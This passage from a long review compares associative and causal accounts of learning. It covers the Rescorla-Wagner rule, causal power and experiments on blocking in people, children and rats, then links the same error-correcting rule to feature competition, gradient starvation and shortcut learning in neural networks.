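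This result requires the learning rate β to be the same on trials with and without the outcome. If β is twice as large when the outcome occurs, the medicine with the high base rate settles at a strength of about 0.06 and the other at 0.18, the opposite order to their powers. If β is twice as large when the outcome is absent, the strengths are about 0.15 and 0.05, which is the right order. But the rule then also makes preventive causes look stronger at high base rates, where Cheng's theory makes them weaker. The rule also needs the reverse setting, with β larger when the outcome occurs, to explain relative validity.

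Cheng shows that the rule computes a similar difference in many experiments with several cues. If every combination of cues adds to a smaller combination that the learner has also seen, the strength of each added cue settles at its ΔP, calculated with the smaller combination present. This is why a blocked cue's strength ends at zero.

The two theories also disagree about the overexpectation design. The experimenter first pairs A and B separately with an outcome, then presents them together with the same outcome. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the pair predicts twice the outcome that occurs, so both cues lose strength. Animals trained with shocks show this loss. Cheng and her colleagues argue that this makes sense for shocks, because two effective causes could have produced them at a higher rate. An outcome such as pregnancy either happens or doesn't, so if A and B each always produce it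 alone, seeing the same outcome when they are combined gives no reason to lower either estimate.

### Experiments on judgements of strength

In *From Covariation to Causation*, Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) held ΔP constant and varied the base rate. In their first experiment, 52 students judged how strongly various rays cause viruses to mutate, and 57 others judged how well various vaccines prevent disease. For each ray or vaccine, they saw 16 records one at a time, eight with it and eight without, and then gave a rating from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for rays that raised the rate of mutation by 25 percentage points and vaccines that lowered the rate of disease by 25 points.

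| Base rate | Power of ray | Rating of ray | Power of vaccine | Rating of vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 34 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 46 | 1.00 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 47 | 0.50 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 58 | 0.33 | 43 |
| 1.00 | – | – | 0.25 | 21 |

Ratings rose with the base rate for rays and fell with it for vaccines, as Cheng's theory predicts. If people judged by ΔP alone, the ratings within each column would be the same.

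Other results from the same experiment count against the theory. Four of the rays had a power of 1, but their ratings fell from 89 to 58 as ΔP fell from 1 to 0.25. Under the theory, rays with a ΔP of 0 should have been rated 0 whenever power was defined, but their ratings rose from 9 to 43 as the base rate rose from 0 to 0.75.

Lober and Shanks (2000) criticised an earlier report of these data, arguing that the outcome may have been more noticeable in one cover story than in the other, so the Rescorla-Wagner learning rates could differ between rays and vaccines. They also ran six experiments in which they held either power or ΔP constant and varied the other. Judgements changed with ΔP even when power stayed the same. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) reanalysed the three experiments that presented the data as summaries and found that average judgements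 had a correlation of 0.98 with ΔP and 0.58 with power.

Buehner and colleagues thought the question about strength was ambiguous. A participant might take it to mean how much difference the ray makes in this group of viruses, many of which mutate anyway, and the correct answer to that is ΔP. In their second experiment, they put productive and preventive causes into one story about ten allergy medicines, which also answered the objection about cover stories. For each medicine, 51 students saw all 72 patients at once, as smiling or frowning faces. Students who thought a medicine caused headaches then estimated how many out of 100 people without headaches would have one if they took it.

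Three medicines with a ΔP of 0.5 had powers of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the median answers were 50, 75 and 100 respectively. Two medicines with a power of 0.75 but different values of ΔP both had a median answer of 75. Of the 50 students who judged both medicines with a ΔP of 0, 47 said neither had any effect. For 80% of the students, answers matched power on more medicines than they matched any other strategy.

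The answer to the new question is, by definition, causal power. The experiment therefore shows that people can work out causal power when asked for it, but it is weaker evidence that they think of causal power when asked how strong a cause is.

Results were noisier when 31 students saw the patients one at a time, but the students still gave higher ratings to medicines with greater power when ΔP was equal. When one medicine had the greater power and another the greater ΔP, 20 students favoured power and 10 favoured ΔP, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some students again judged that medicines with a ΔP of 0 had an effect. A final experiment with 16 students suggested that this came from misreading the data, because everyone who judged that such a medicine had an effect had also misjudged whether headaches were more common with it than without it.

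### Whether a link exists, and how strong it is

Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed that many participants were judging whether the cause has any effect at all, rather than how strong the effect is. A learner can be sure that a weak effect exists, or doubt that an apparently strong one does. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite smoking and lung cancer, where ΔP is only about 0.00083 but nobody doubts the link. People's judgements also depend on how many cases they have seen, while ΔP and power do not.

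Their measure, causal support, compares a causal model in which only the background causes the effect with one in which both the background and c cause it.

support = log [P(data | c is a cause) / P(data | c is not a cause)]

The strengths of the causes are unknown, so each probability is an average over all their possible values. Suppose the effect occurs in none of 16 cases, eight without c and eight with it. If c were a cause, and its power were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it would fail to produce the effect eight times in a row with probability 1/9. Support is then log(1/9), or about −2.2, which is evidence against a link. If the effect occurs in all 16 cases, c could not have made it more frequent, because it already occurs every time without c. Support is then about 0.3, close to neutral.

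This explains why ratings of the useless rays rose with the base rate. At a base rate of 0, participants had eight chances to see a ray work, but at 0.75 they had only two, so the evidence that the ray did nothing was weaker. Across all the rays, causal support correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for power.

Causal support also fits a pattern in Lober and Shanks's summary data that neither strength measure can explain. Three causes had a ΔP of 0.4 and base rates of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and people gave the lowest rating to the cause with a base rate of 0.4. A rise from 12 to 24 cases out of 30 is more likely to be a coincidence than a rise from 0 to 12 or from 18 to 30. However, when Lober and Shanks showed cases one at a time, neither ΔP nor support predicted individual judgements well (correlations were between 0.34 and 0.47).

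Griffiths and Tenenbaum also show that the best estimate of a cause's strength depends on how we assume causes combine. The best estimate is power if causes act independently, as Cheng assumes, and ΔP if each cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum think the right assumption depends on the mechanism.

In *When Is a Cause the "Same"?* (2007), Liljeholm and Cheng objected that a cause can't always change the rate of its effect by the same amount in different situations. A medicine that adds 75 percentage points to the headache rate in one group cannot do so in a group where two thirds already have headaches. They tested which measure people expect to stay the same across situations, without asking anyone to judge strength.

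Fifty students saw two studies, one of medicine A alone and one of A and B together, and then said whether B causes headaches. For half of the students, A raised the number of patients with headaches from 16 to 22 out of 24, while A and B together raised it from 0 to 18. Power was 0.75 in both studies, but ΔP was 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Of these 25 students, 18 said B was not a cause. For the other 25, ΔP was the same in both studies but power differed, and only 5 said B was not a cause. In a second experiment, 30 students judged whether a single medicine worked in the same way in three studies. ΔP varied equally for everyone. When power stayed constant, 5 of 15 students thought the medicine interacted with something else, compared with 13 of 15 when power varied. Causal support varied along with ΔP in these experiments, so it cannot explain the answers either.

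The students saw each patient before and after treatment, so they could have ignored everyone who already had a headache and counted how many of the rest developed one. In the first pair of studies, this gives 6 out of 8 and 18 out of 24. Those proportions equal the causal power, but a student could compare them without any theory of how causes combine. Liljeholm and Cheng say the pattern also appeared with separate groups of treated and untreated patients, where this shortcut isn't available. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014), in *When is a cause the "same"?*, dispute Liljeholm and Cheng's conclusion and describe people's generalisation across contexts as incoherent.

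## How experiments separate causal reasoning from association in people and rats

Causal power describes what a cause does to its effect, so to estimate it, a learner must know which event is the cause. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't use this information. The event the learner sees first is the cue and the event to predict is the outcome, whether the cue is a food that causes a rash or a rash caused by an allergy. Psychologists can therefore keep the events the same and change only what people believe about their causes. If those beliefs affect what people learn, a rule that uses only cues and outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

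### The direction of causation

Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, asked 24 students in Frankfurt to read descriptions of fictitious people. In the first 48 descriptions, everyone with pale skin had a certain condition and nobody else did. In the next 96, the pale people were also underweight. Half of the students believed that the condition was a viral disease and that pale skin and low weight were its effects. The other half believed that the condition was a new kind of emotional response in observers, caused by a person's appearance, so the same features were possible causes. Both groups saw the same descriptions and correct answers, so an associative rule predicts the same amount of blocking in each.

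Waldmann and Holyoak predicted blocking only for causes. As with other blocked causes, students can't tell whether low weight produces the response, because they never see anyone who is underweight but not pale. When paleness and low weight are instead effects of a virus, students can see that it produces both, and learning that it causes one gives them no reason to doubt that it causes the other.

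The ratings matched this prediction. Students who thought of the features as causes rated low weight far below pale skin, and most of them volunteered that they had never seen an underweight person with normal skin. Among students who thought of the features as effects, the difference was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Waldmann and Holyoak asked 20 students how well each feature predicted the condition, and this time blocking appeared in both groups. They explained that people can be underweight for many reasons, so low weight is poor evidence for this virus even if the virus always produces it. Their third experiment used an unfamiliar situation so that students could not rely on such knowledge. Students learned about buttons that might switch on a bank's alarm, or about lights that might show the alarm was on. Blocking appeared for the buttons but not for the lights.

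Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, argued that these experiments had not measured blocking properly. By the end of the first experiment, students had seen the condition with pale skin 72 times but with low weight only 48 times. Even a learning rule without competition between cues could therefore produce a lower rating for low weight. A proper test compares the added cue with another cue that has appeared equally often, but with a partner that doesn't predict the outcome by itself. The finding of no blocking for the alarm lights also came from only 12 students, who may have assumed that the second light had been on all along in another room. That assumption would justify giving both lights the same rating.

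In a different design by Shanks and Lopez, some fictitious patients had symptoms A and B together, others had B alone, and all of them had disease 1, so A was redundant. Other patients had C and D together and had disease 2, while patients with D alone were healthy, so C was informative. Students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each symptom was associated with its disease. The table shows the average ratings from the three groups in which the cues were effects and were named only with letters, so that students could not think of other causes for them.

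| Cover story | Students | Informative cue | Redundant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of diseases | 16 | 78 | 56 |
| Warning lights in a chemical plant | 32 | 75 | 57 |
| Symptoms of diseases, with ΔP made equal | 52 | 67 | 58 |

A causal model also predicts the first two results, which had seemed to show that effects compete. Disease 2 always produced symptom C, whereas disease 1 produced symptom A in only half of its patients, so ΔP from disease to symptom was 1 for C and 0.5 for A. Shanks and Lopez removed this difference in the third experiment by adding patients who had disease 2 with a different symptom, which lowered ΔP for the informative symptom to 0.5. The difference between the ratings shrank to 8 points but was still statistically significant. Waldmann and Holyoak's theory predicts no difference here, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule still predicts one.

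Shanks and Lopez also offered an associative explanation for why the Frankfurt students did not show blocking. These students knew they would have to rate the features as effects of a disease. After each description, they may have mentally reversed the order of events, so that the disease became the cue and the features became its outcomes. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no competition between outcomes of the same cue. This explanation could be true, but it would still mean that beliefs about causes can determine which event the learner treats as the cue.

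*Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning* (Waldmann, 2000) reported four more experiments in which competition depended on whether the cues were causes or effects. Waldmann and Walker (2005) found that people distinguish causes from effects best when the task is undemanding and the causal story is convincing. This may explain much of the conflict in the evidence. For example, the third experiment by Shanks and Lopez had 12 types of trial, and near the end of training students still got 11% to 35% of their predictions wrong, depending on the type.

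People also distinguish causes from signals. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes an experiment in which people saw abstract pictures shortly before a tank was destroyed. They rated the relationship between the same pictures and the destruction differently depending on whether the pictures represented weapons or indicator lights. Children aged four and eight showed a similar effect in a task about predicting rain.

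### Revising a judgement about an absent cue

In the blocking experiments so far, the learner knows about one cue before the second is introduced. An experimenter can also reverse the order, first pairing A and B together with the outcome and then pairing A alone with it. People often lower their rating of B during the second stage, even though B is absent, an effect called backward blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect because it changes the strength only of cues that are present.

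Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994), in *Cue Competition in Causality Judgments*, observed such changes trial by trial. Students followed a hypothetical patient's 16-day allergy test. Each day the patient ate food X with either A or B, and the students then rated all three foods. Their ratings of a food changed significantly even on days when the patient did not eat it.

Van Hamme and Wasserman modified the Rescorla-Wagner rule to account for this. The new rule also updates relevant cues that are absent, by giving them a negative salience:

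ΔV_absent = α_absent × β × (λ − ΣV), with α_absent < 0

The sum ΣV still includes only the cues that are present. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 0.5, a cue's salience is 0.4 when present and −0.2 when absent, and β is 0.5. When A appears alone with the outcome, the prediction error is 0.5, so A rises by 0.1 to 0.6 and B falls by 0.05 to 0.45. With further trials, A approaches 1 and B approaches 0.25. If A instead appears alone without the outcome, A approaches 0 and B rises towards 0.75. The learner now credits B with the earlier outcomes because it has found that A alone does not produce the outcome.

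The modification can apply only to relevant absent cues, since otherwise every absent food would gain or lose associative strength at each meal. This requires the learner to somehow register that B could have been present but wasn't.

David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik (2004) used backward blocking to test causal reasoning in three- and four-year-olds. They showed the children a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called blickets, touched it. Blocks A and B activated the machine together, and then A either did or did not activate it alone. Children were more likely to call B a blicket if A had failed.

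A child could reach this answer by comparing possible causal models. Suppose that each block has a probability p of being a blicket, independently of the other, and that one blicket is enough to activate the machine. After both blocks activate it together, the probability that B is a blicket is

p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

If p is one half, this probability is 0.67. If A then activates the machine by itself, A explains the earlier result, so the probability that B is a blicket returns to 0.5. If A doesn't activate the machine, B must be a blicket.

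Both accounts therefore predict that B's rating will move in the direction that Sobel and colleagues observed. They differ on whether the base rate of blickets matters. On the Bayesian account, if one block in six is a blicket, the probability that B is one falls from 0.55 to 0.17 after A works alone. If five in six are blickets, it barely changes, from 0.86 to 0.83. Under Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule, B ends at the same strength in both cases. Sobel and colleagues varied the proportion of blickets among other blocks and found that it influenced children's judgements of B, which they took as evidence for Bayesian inference about causal structure.

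Musca and Vallabha dispute that conclusion in *A non-Bayesian Account of the “Causal Reasoning” in Sobel, Tenenbaum & Gopnik*. In principle, associative learning could also be sensitive to base rates if features shared by all the blocks, such as their general shape, gained strength whenever a block worked.

Comparing the children who saw A work with those who saw A fail has another problem. Backward blocking means lowering one's opinion of B after seeing A work, but the two groups could also differ because children raised their opinion of B after seeing A fail. In 2009 McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used a better comparison, in which A and B activated the machine together and then an unrelated block, C, activated it alone. By this standard, children of five and six showed backward blocking, and it was as strong as their forward blocking. Four-year-olds did not show backward blocking.

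Benton, Kamper and colleagues, in *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater* (2024), asked what happens when children have more blocks to consider. The researchers expected children to rely more on association as the number of blocks grew. With four blocks, a child who learns by association has to remember only four strengths, one per block, while a child who reasons about which blocks are blickets has 16 possible combinations to consider.

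In the first experiment, 63 children aged five and six saw three objects activate a machine together, then learned about one of them and revised their judgements of the other two. In the second experiment, which demanded more memory and attention, children did not revise their judgements. Across both experiments, a simple associative model matched the children's answers better than a simple Bayesian one. This weakens the case for using backward blocking as a sign of causal reasoning, although a child who reasons about causes but loses track of the objects could also fail the harder task.

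### Whether effects add up

As the example of apples and beans showed, people can infer that a blocked food is harmless if the effects of foods add up and the reaction to the first food is not already as severe as it can be.

Beckers, Miller and colleagues, in *Reasoning Rats* (2006), describe experiments that varied both conditions in people. In one from 2005, participants learned that two foods each caused an allergic reaction. If the two foods together caused a stronger reaction, later training with other foods produced strong blocking. If together they caused the same reaction as either food alone, there was little or no blocking. Blocking was also weaker when the reaction was already as severe as the scale allowed. In other studies, a demanding second task reduced blocking without interfering with simpler learning, as expected if blocking takes mental effort.

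Beckers and colleagues then tested the same two conditions in rats. In their first experiment, with 72 rats, some received shocks of the same strength after cue C, after cue D, and after C and D together, which was evidence that effects do not add up. Other rats received as many shocks but never experienced both a pair of cues and each cue in that pair alone. Ordinary blocking training followed, with 12 shocks after a sound, A, and then four shocks after A and a series of clicks together. Control rats had their first 12 shocks after a different sound. The experimenters measured how much the clicks alone made thirsty rats stop pressing a lever for water.

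In their third experiment, the rats first received shocks of two strengths without any cues. Blocking training then used either the stronger or the weaker shock. The table gives the blocking effect as the difference between the blocked and control rats, in standard deviations.

| Earlier experience | Blocking effect |
|---|---|
| Two cues together brought the same shock as each alone | −0.07 |
| Three separate cues each brought a shock | 1.53 |
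| One cue, and a pair of other cues, brought a shock | 2.48 |
| Shocks of 0.4 and 0.75 milliamps, then training with 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Shocks of 0.75 and 1 milliamp, then training with 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Shocks of 0.4 and 0.75 milliamps, then training with 0.4 | 1.38 |

Blocking disappeared when the rats had evidence against additivity, and also when the training shock was the strongest they had ever felt. The fourth and fifth rows are particularly informative because both groups had the same blocking training and differed only in whether they had previously felt a stronger shock. On the causal reading, a rat that knows a stronger shock is possible can conclude that the clicks add nothing, but a rat that doesn't know this can't tell whether they do.

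The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that shock strength has the opposite effect. Beckers and colleagues simulated the rule with a larger λ, a larger β or both for the maximal shock. With their parameter values, the clicks' associative strength ends up 0.41 lower in blocked rats than in control rats when the shock is maximal, but only 0.11 to 0.23 lower when it is not.

One associative explanation of the first experiment is that learners start to treat each combination of cues as a new event, which weakens blocking. Livesey and Boakes had proposed this for similar results in people, and it resembles Soto's explanation of failed blocking experiments. Beckers and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. First, in people, evidence against additivity reduces blocking even when it arrives after the blocking trials, too late to change how people perceived the cues. Second, if the rats had treated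 A and the clicks as a single new event, the control rats should have shown less fear of the clicks alone, but they did not.

Mark Haselgrove proposed a different associative explanation in 2010. Cues can share elements, so training with some cues also gives some associative strength to others. In these experiments A, B and the clicks were all sounds, as were two of the three cues used in the earlier training. If the Rescorla-Wagner rule operates on shared and distinctive elements separately, the earlier training changes the associative strengths that cues have at the start of the blocking stage. Haselgrove argued that this could explain the effects of additivity training without any reasoning. The explanation doesn't extend easily to the third experiment, where no cues accompanied the early shocks.

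The evidence for reasoning also has weaknesses. In the second experiment, showing rats that effects add up did not reliably strengthen blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume additivity from the start, which is plausible but not what they had predicted. Each group contained only 12 rats. Beckers was also the senior author of a later paper, by Maes and colleagues, that reported 15 failures to obtain blocking. An experiment about what removes blocking is hard to interpret if blocking sometimes fails to appear for unknown reasons.

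### Producing an event or observing it

The barometer example suggests a more direct test, which compares what a learner expects after observing an event with what it expects after producing the event. Aaron Blaisdell, Kosuke Sawa, Kenneth Leising and Michael Waldmann reported in 2006 that rats form different expectations in the two cases.

Their rats learned that a light came before a tone on some trials and before food on others. The light corresponds to the air pressure, the tone to the barometer reading and the food to the storm. In the test, some rats heard the tone regardless of what they did, while others could produce it by pressing a new lever. Rats that had only heard the tone looked for food more often than rats that had produced it.

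Links from tone to light and from light to food don't predict this difference, because the tone is the same in both cases. On the causal reading, a rat that hears the tone infers that the light occurred and expects food. A rat that has just pressed the lever can attribute the tone to the press, so it has no reason to infer the light. The probability of food given that the rat hears the tone, P(food | tone), therefore differs from the probability given that the rat produces it, P(food | do(tone)).

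Dominic Dwyer, Michelle Starns and Robert Honey challenged this interpretation in 2009. A rat can't press a lever and search the food tray at the same time, so pressing may reduce searching whatever the rat believes. Blaisdell and colleagues had also trained other rats on a chain in which the tone led to the light and the light led to food. These rats searched for food about equally often whether they had produced the tone or only heard it, as they should if the tone causes the light. Competition between the two actions should have reduced searching here too, unless the groups differed in how much they pressed or how well they had learned.

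Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012), in *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, tried instead to explain rats' interventions by chains of associations. Sixty rats learned to press a lever for water, then learned that pressing it produced a harmless tone. With the lever removed, half heard the tone twice just before a loud clicking noise. The others heard the tone and the noise separately.

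When the lever returned, rats that had experienced the tone with the noise pressed it less, although pressing now produced neither sound. The reduction disappeared if the rats had meanwhile heard the noise alone 24 times, which made it less unpleasant, or the tone 60 times without the noise. The reduction therefore depended on the tone's link to the noise and on how much the rats disliked the noise. Polack and colleagues concluded that the rats were avoiding the tone to avoid the noise, using a chain of associations from pressing to tone to noise.

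They take this as a sign of causal learning, because a mere signal gives no reason to intervene. People don't ask a weather forecaster to predict sunshine in the hope of getting it. But a chain of associations would lead a rat to avoid producing the tone whether the tone caused the noise or merely signalled it. Their first experiment had no common cause of the two events, like the light in the experiment with Blaisdell's rats. It shows that associations can produce sensible interventions when the cue is a cause, or at least when the rat has no evidence that it isn't. A learner with only such a chain would also push the mercury in a barometer back up to prevent a storm. An agent that pursues a proxy goal makes a comparable mistake when it works to bring about something that only accompanied its reward.

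### Reasoning with propositions

Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argued from this kind of evidence that people learn associations by reasoning about propositions, and that no separate mechanism forms links automatically. A link between a tone and a shock only allows the tone to bring the shock to mind. A proposition states how the two are related, for example that the tone causes the shock or only signals it, and it can be true or false. In their view, unconscious processes of memory and perception still supply what people reason about.

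Some of the supporting evidence is much older than the blocking experiments with allergies. In *Do Associations Explain Mental Models of Cause?*, Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2011) credit William Brewer with pointing out in 1974 that people who develop a conditioned response can usually state the rule, for example that a shock follows the tone but not the light. Telling them that no more shocks will come often stops the response at once, and disconnecting the electrodes works even better. An error-correcting rule would need many trials without a shock to produce the same change.

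Barberia and colleagues don't think this rules out associations. Awareness of the rule could result from associations, in which case people who haven't formed the association would also be unaware of the rule. Telling people the shocks are over also changes the situation, and animals' conditioned responses depend on the situation too.

Their main objection is that propositional theories are hard to disprove. They illustrate this with a maze that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik built in 1930, which had a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats that met the block on the short path tended to switch directly to the long one. Rats following a chain of habits would have tried the medium path first, so the result favours Tolman's view that rats have a map of the maze. But if the rats had tried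 the medium path, a defender of Tolman's view could have said that the rats' map was incomplete. Almost any behaviour can follow rationally from some set of beliefs, so a propositional theory is hard to test unless the theorist states in advance what the learner believes. The suggestion that rats assume additivity by default is open to the same criticism.

Barberia and colleagues also distinguish between what a learner computes and how the learner computes it. A propositional account can correctly describe the conclusions people reach about causes even if an associative network produces them. They offer a simple associative network that combines individual links into causal chains. If they are right, we can't tell which mechanism is responsible just from seeing that someone behaves as if they had a causal model.

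According to a two-process theory, people both reason and learn through an automatic associative system. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes how the two might interact. Knowledge might change how people represent the cues before any association forms. It might change how they translate an associative expectation into a judgement or an action. Or reasoning and association might both contribute to a single expectation of the outcome, so that reasoning affects the prediction error and therefore later associative learning. The third possibility would explain why instructions can influence learning as well as what people say about it.

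The best-known evidence that association and conscious expectation are separate processes comes from a 1985 experiment by Pierre Perruchet. People heard a tone on every trial, and on a random half of trials a puff of air to the eye followed. After several puffs in a row, people thought another puff was less likely (the gambler's fallacy), but they blinked more at the tone. An associative rule predicts the increase in blinking, because each pairing strengthens the link between tone and puff. If conscious expectation controlled the blinks, people should have blinked less. Critics reply that recent puffs may make people more ready to blink, without any learning about the tone.

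If association and reasoning are separate processes, either could produce cue competition. Schmidt and De Houwer tested this by having people respond to colours while words or shapes that were irrelevant to the task predicted the colour, so participants had no reason to work out which cue mattered. In two large online studies, they found no evidence of overshadowing or blocking. This fits Beckers and colleagues' suggestion that the associative system may link whatever occurs together, provided the learner attends to it, and that competition arises when people or animals reason about those links.

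By contrast, Greenaway found in a 2024 thesis that instructions reduced blocking in judgements but hardly affected memory, which suggests that some competition happens during learning and that reasoning can't easily undo it. However, Greenaway's participants were trying to learn about the cues, while Schmidt and De Houwer's were not. Cue competition may therefore require people to attend to the cues as possible predictors, but not to reason deliberately about each one.

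Researchers still use both kinds of explanation. Benton and colleagues propose that children can reason about causes but fall back on association when the task is demanding, which is similar to what Waldmann and Walker found in adults. Others still use associative theories, for example Fixman and colleagues in their 2026 simulations. None of these theories yet predicts how demanding a task must be before a learner switches from causal reasoning to association.

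## Competition between features when neural networks are trained

The debate over association versus reasoning has lasted so long partly because researchers cannot directly observe the learning rule in a rat's brain. With a neural network, they know the training rule because they wrote it, and for the simplest kind of network it is the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

### One rule with two histories

A linear model multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, so its prediction is Σ w_j x_j. If the correct answer is y, the squared error is ½(y − Σ w_j x_j)². Gradient descent reduces this error by moving each weight a small distance down the slope:

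Δw_i = η × x_i × (y − Σ w_j x_j)

Here η is the learning rate. Let each feature stand for a cue, with x_i equal to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and let y equal λ. Then the weights of absent cues don't change, and the weight of each present cue changes by η × (λ − ΣV). This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with η in place of α_i × β.

The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this update in 1960, and it became known as the delta rule. Rescorla and Wagner reached it almost independently through their work on conditioning, according to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (Milin, Tucker and Divjak, 2020). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that the two rules were the same, according to *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025). Qiao also finds the rule in some attention layers, where it operates within a prompt and not during training.

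In a linear model, features can differ in salience because their values differ in scale. If feature i has the value s_i when present, it contributes V_i = s_i × w_i to the prediction, and each update changes this contribution by η × s_i² × (λ − ΣV). The feature's salience is therefore proportional to the square of its scale.

### Two features that predict the same label

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and two features always have the same sign as the label. Feature A takes the values 3 and −3, and feature B takes the values 1 and −1. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate η is 0.01. The first error is 1, so A's contribution to the correct answer rises by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and B's by 0.01. The next error is 0.9, so the contributions rise by 0.081 and 0.009. Training ends with contributions of 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B, as in overshadowing. If the features later have opposite signs,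 the output has A's sign and a magnitude of 0.8.

Dividing A by three, as a change of units might do, would make each feature contribute half of the output. The features would carry the same information as before, but the model would no longer follow A when the two conflict.

Now suppose A is right on only 90% of the examples, while B is still always right. The table shows the contributions when each step uses the average gradient over all examples.

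| Step | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Feature the model follows in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | A |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.19 | A |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.34 | A |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.53 | B |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.83 | B |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 | B |

A's contribution is larger than B's early in training because A has a larger scale. By step 40, the error on the examples where A is right is only 0.15. On the examples where A is wrong, the output is −0.47 when it should be 1, an error of 1.47. Errors where A is right increase both contributions, while errors where A is wrong increase B's and reduce A's. The examples where A is wrong are rare, but their errors are about ten times as large, so from this point A's contribution shrinks and B's keeps growing.

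B overtakes A at about step 160. A model stopped at step 100 gets 90% of examples right and follows A every time the features disagree, even though its squared error had already fallen by more than three quarters by step 40. If A is right 99% of the time, B takes about 1,630 steps to overtake it. If A is always right, B never overtakes it, because there are no exceptions.

### Gradient starvation

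Most classifiers are neural networks with several layers, and they usually minimise a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the network's output and its sign gives the predicted class. Competition between features still occurs, in a form called gradient starvation. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for cases where common features slow down learning about rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. The mechanism works as follows:

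1. Each example affects the weights in proportion to its remaining error, which is 1/(1 + e^(yf)). At the start f is near 0, so every example has an error of about 0.5.
2. The network learns the strongest feature fastest. On every example that contains this feature, yf rises.
3. Once yf reaches 5, the error on that example is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start.
4. Weaker features in the same examples depend on the same error, so they now receive a signal about 75 times smaller, although they predict the label as well as they ever did.

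Under cross-entropy the error never reaches exactly zero, so learning about the weaker features becomes extremely slow but doesn't stop.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They define a feature's strength by how much the network's output along that feature changes when the weights change. If two features appear in some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

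They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not make it use the second coordinate, and neither did several standard changes to the optimiser, architecture and regularisation. As in the first example with A and B, one feature already fitted every training point, so there were no exceptions from which the network could learn the other.

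Many of the early cases of such shortcuts came from image classifiers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a standard network to tell blond hair from dark hair. It classified 94.6% of test images correctly overall, but only about 40% of those showing blond men.

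Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the digit's colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of training images. When the experimenters reversed the correlation, accuracy fell from 91% to 24%. But they had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was the better predictor in training, and any learner trained for high accuracy should have used it. An experiment can show that a network is biased towards shortcuts only if the shortcut predicts the labels no better than the intended feature does.

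### Simplicity and availability

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. In one of their experiments, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four kinds of image network learned the task perfectly. Randomly swapping the photographs between images then hardly changed the networks' answers, but swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy on photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn.

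In another dataset, one simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and 49 complex features each predicted it perfectly. The two classes occupied seven alternating bands along each complex feature, so a single cut-off could not separate them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned to classify new examples perfectly. When the simple feature was included in training, accuracy fell to about 95%, and randomising that feature reduced it to chance. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix this.

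The linear model above would eventually have switched to a reliable feature. The networks did not, probably because they memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature individually. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, well above the 95% available from the simple feature, although they seem to have learned nothing general from the other features. Once a network has memorised an exception, its error on that example disappears, so training on the example no longer moves it towards a better feature.

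In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that determine which feature a network uses. Predictivity is the probability that the feature gives the right label, and it corresponds to how well a cue predicts an outcome. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input, and it corresponds roughly to a cue's salience.

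Researchers generated artificial data with two noisy features and changed one feature's availability by multiplying it by a constant. They measured how much more a network relied on that feature than the statistically best classifier would. This shortcut bias runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the network relies on the feature as much as the best classifier does. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied on the more available one. They also did so when the more available feature was only 85% predictive, provided it was amplified enough, for example by a factor of 64. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

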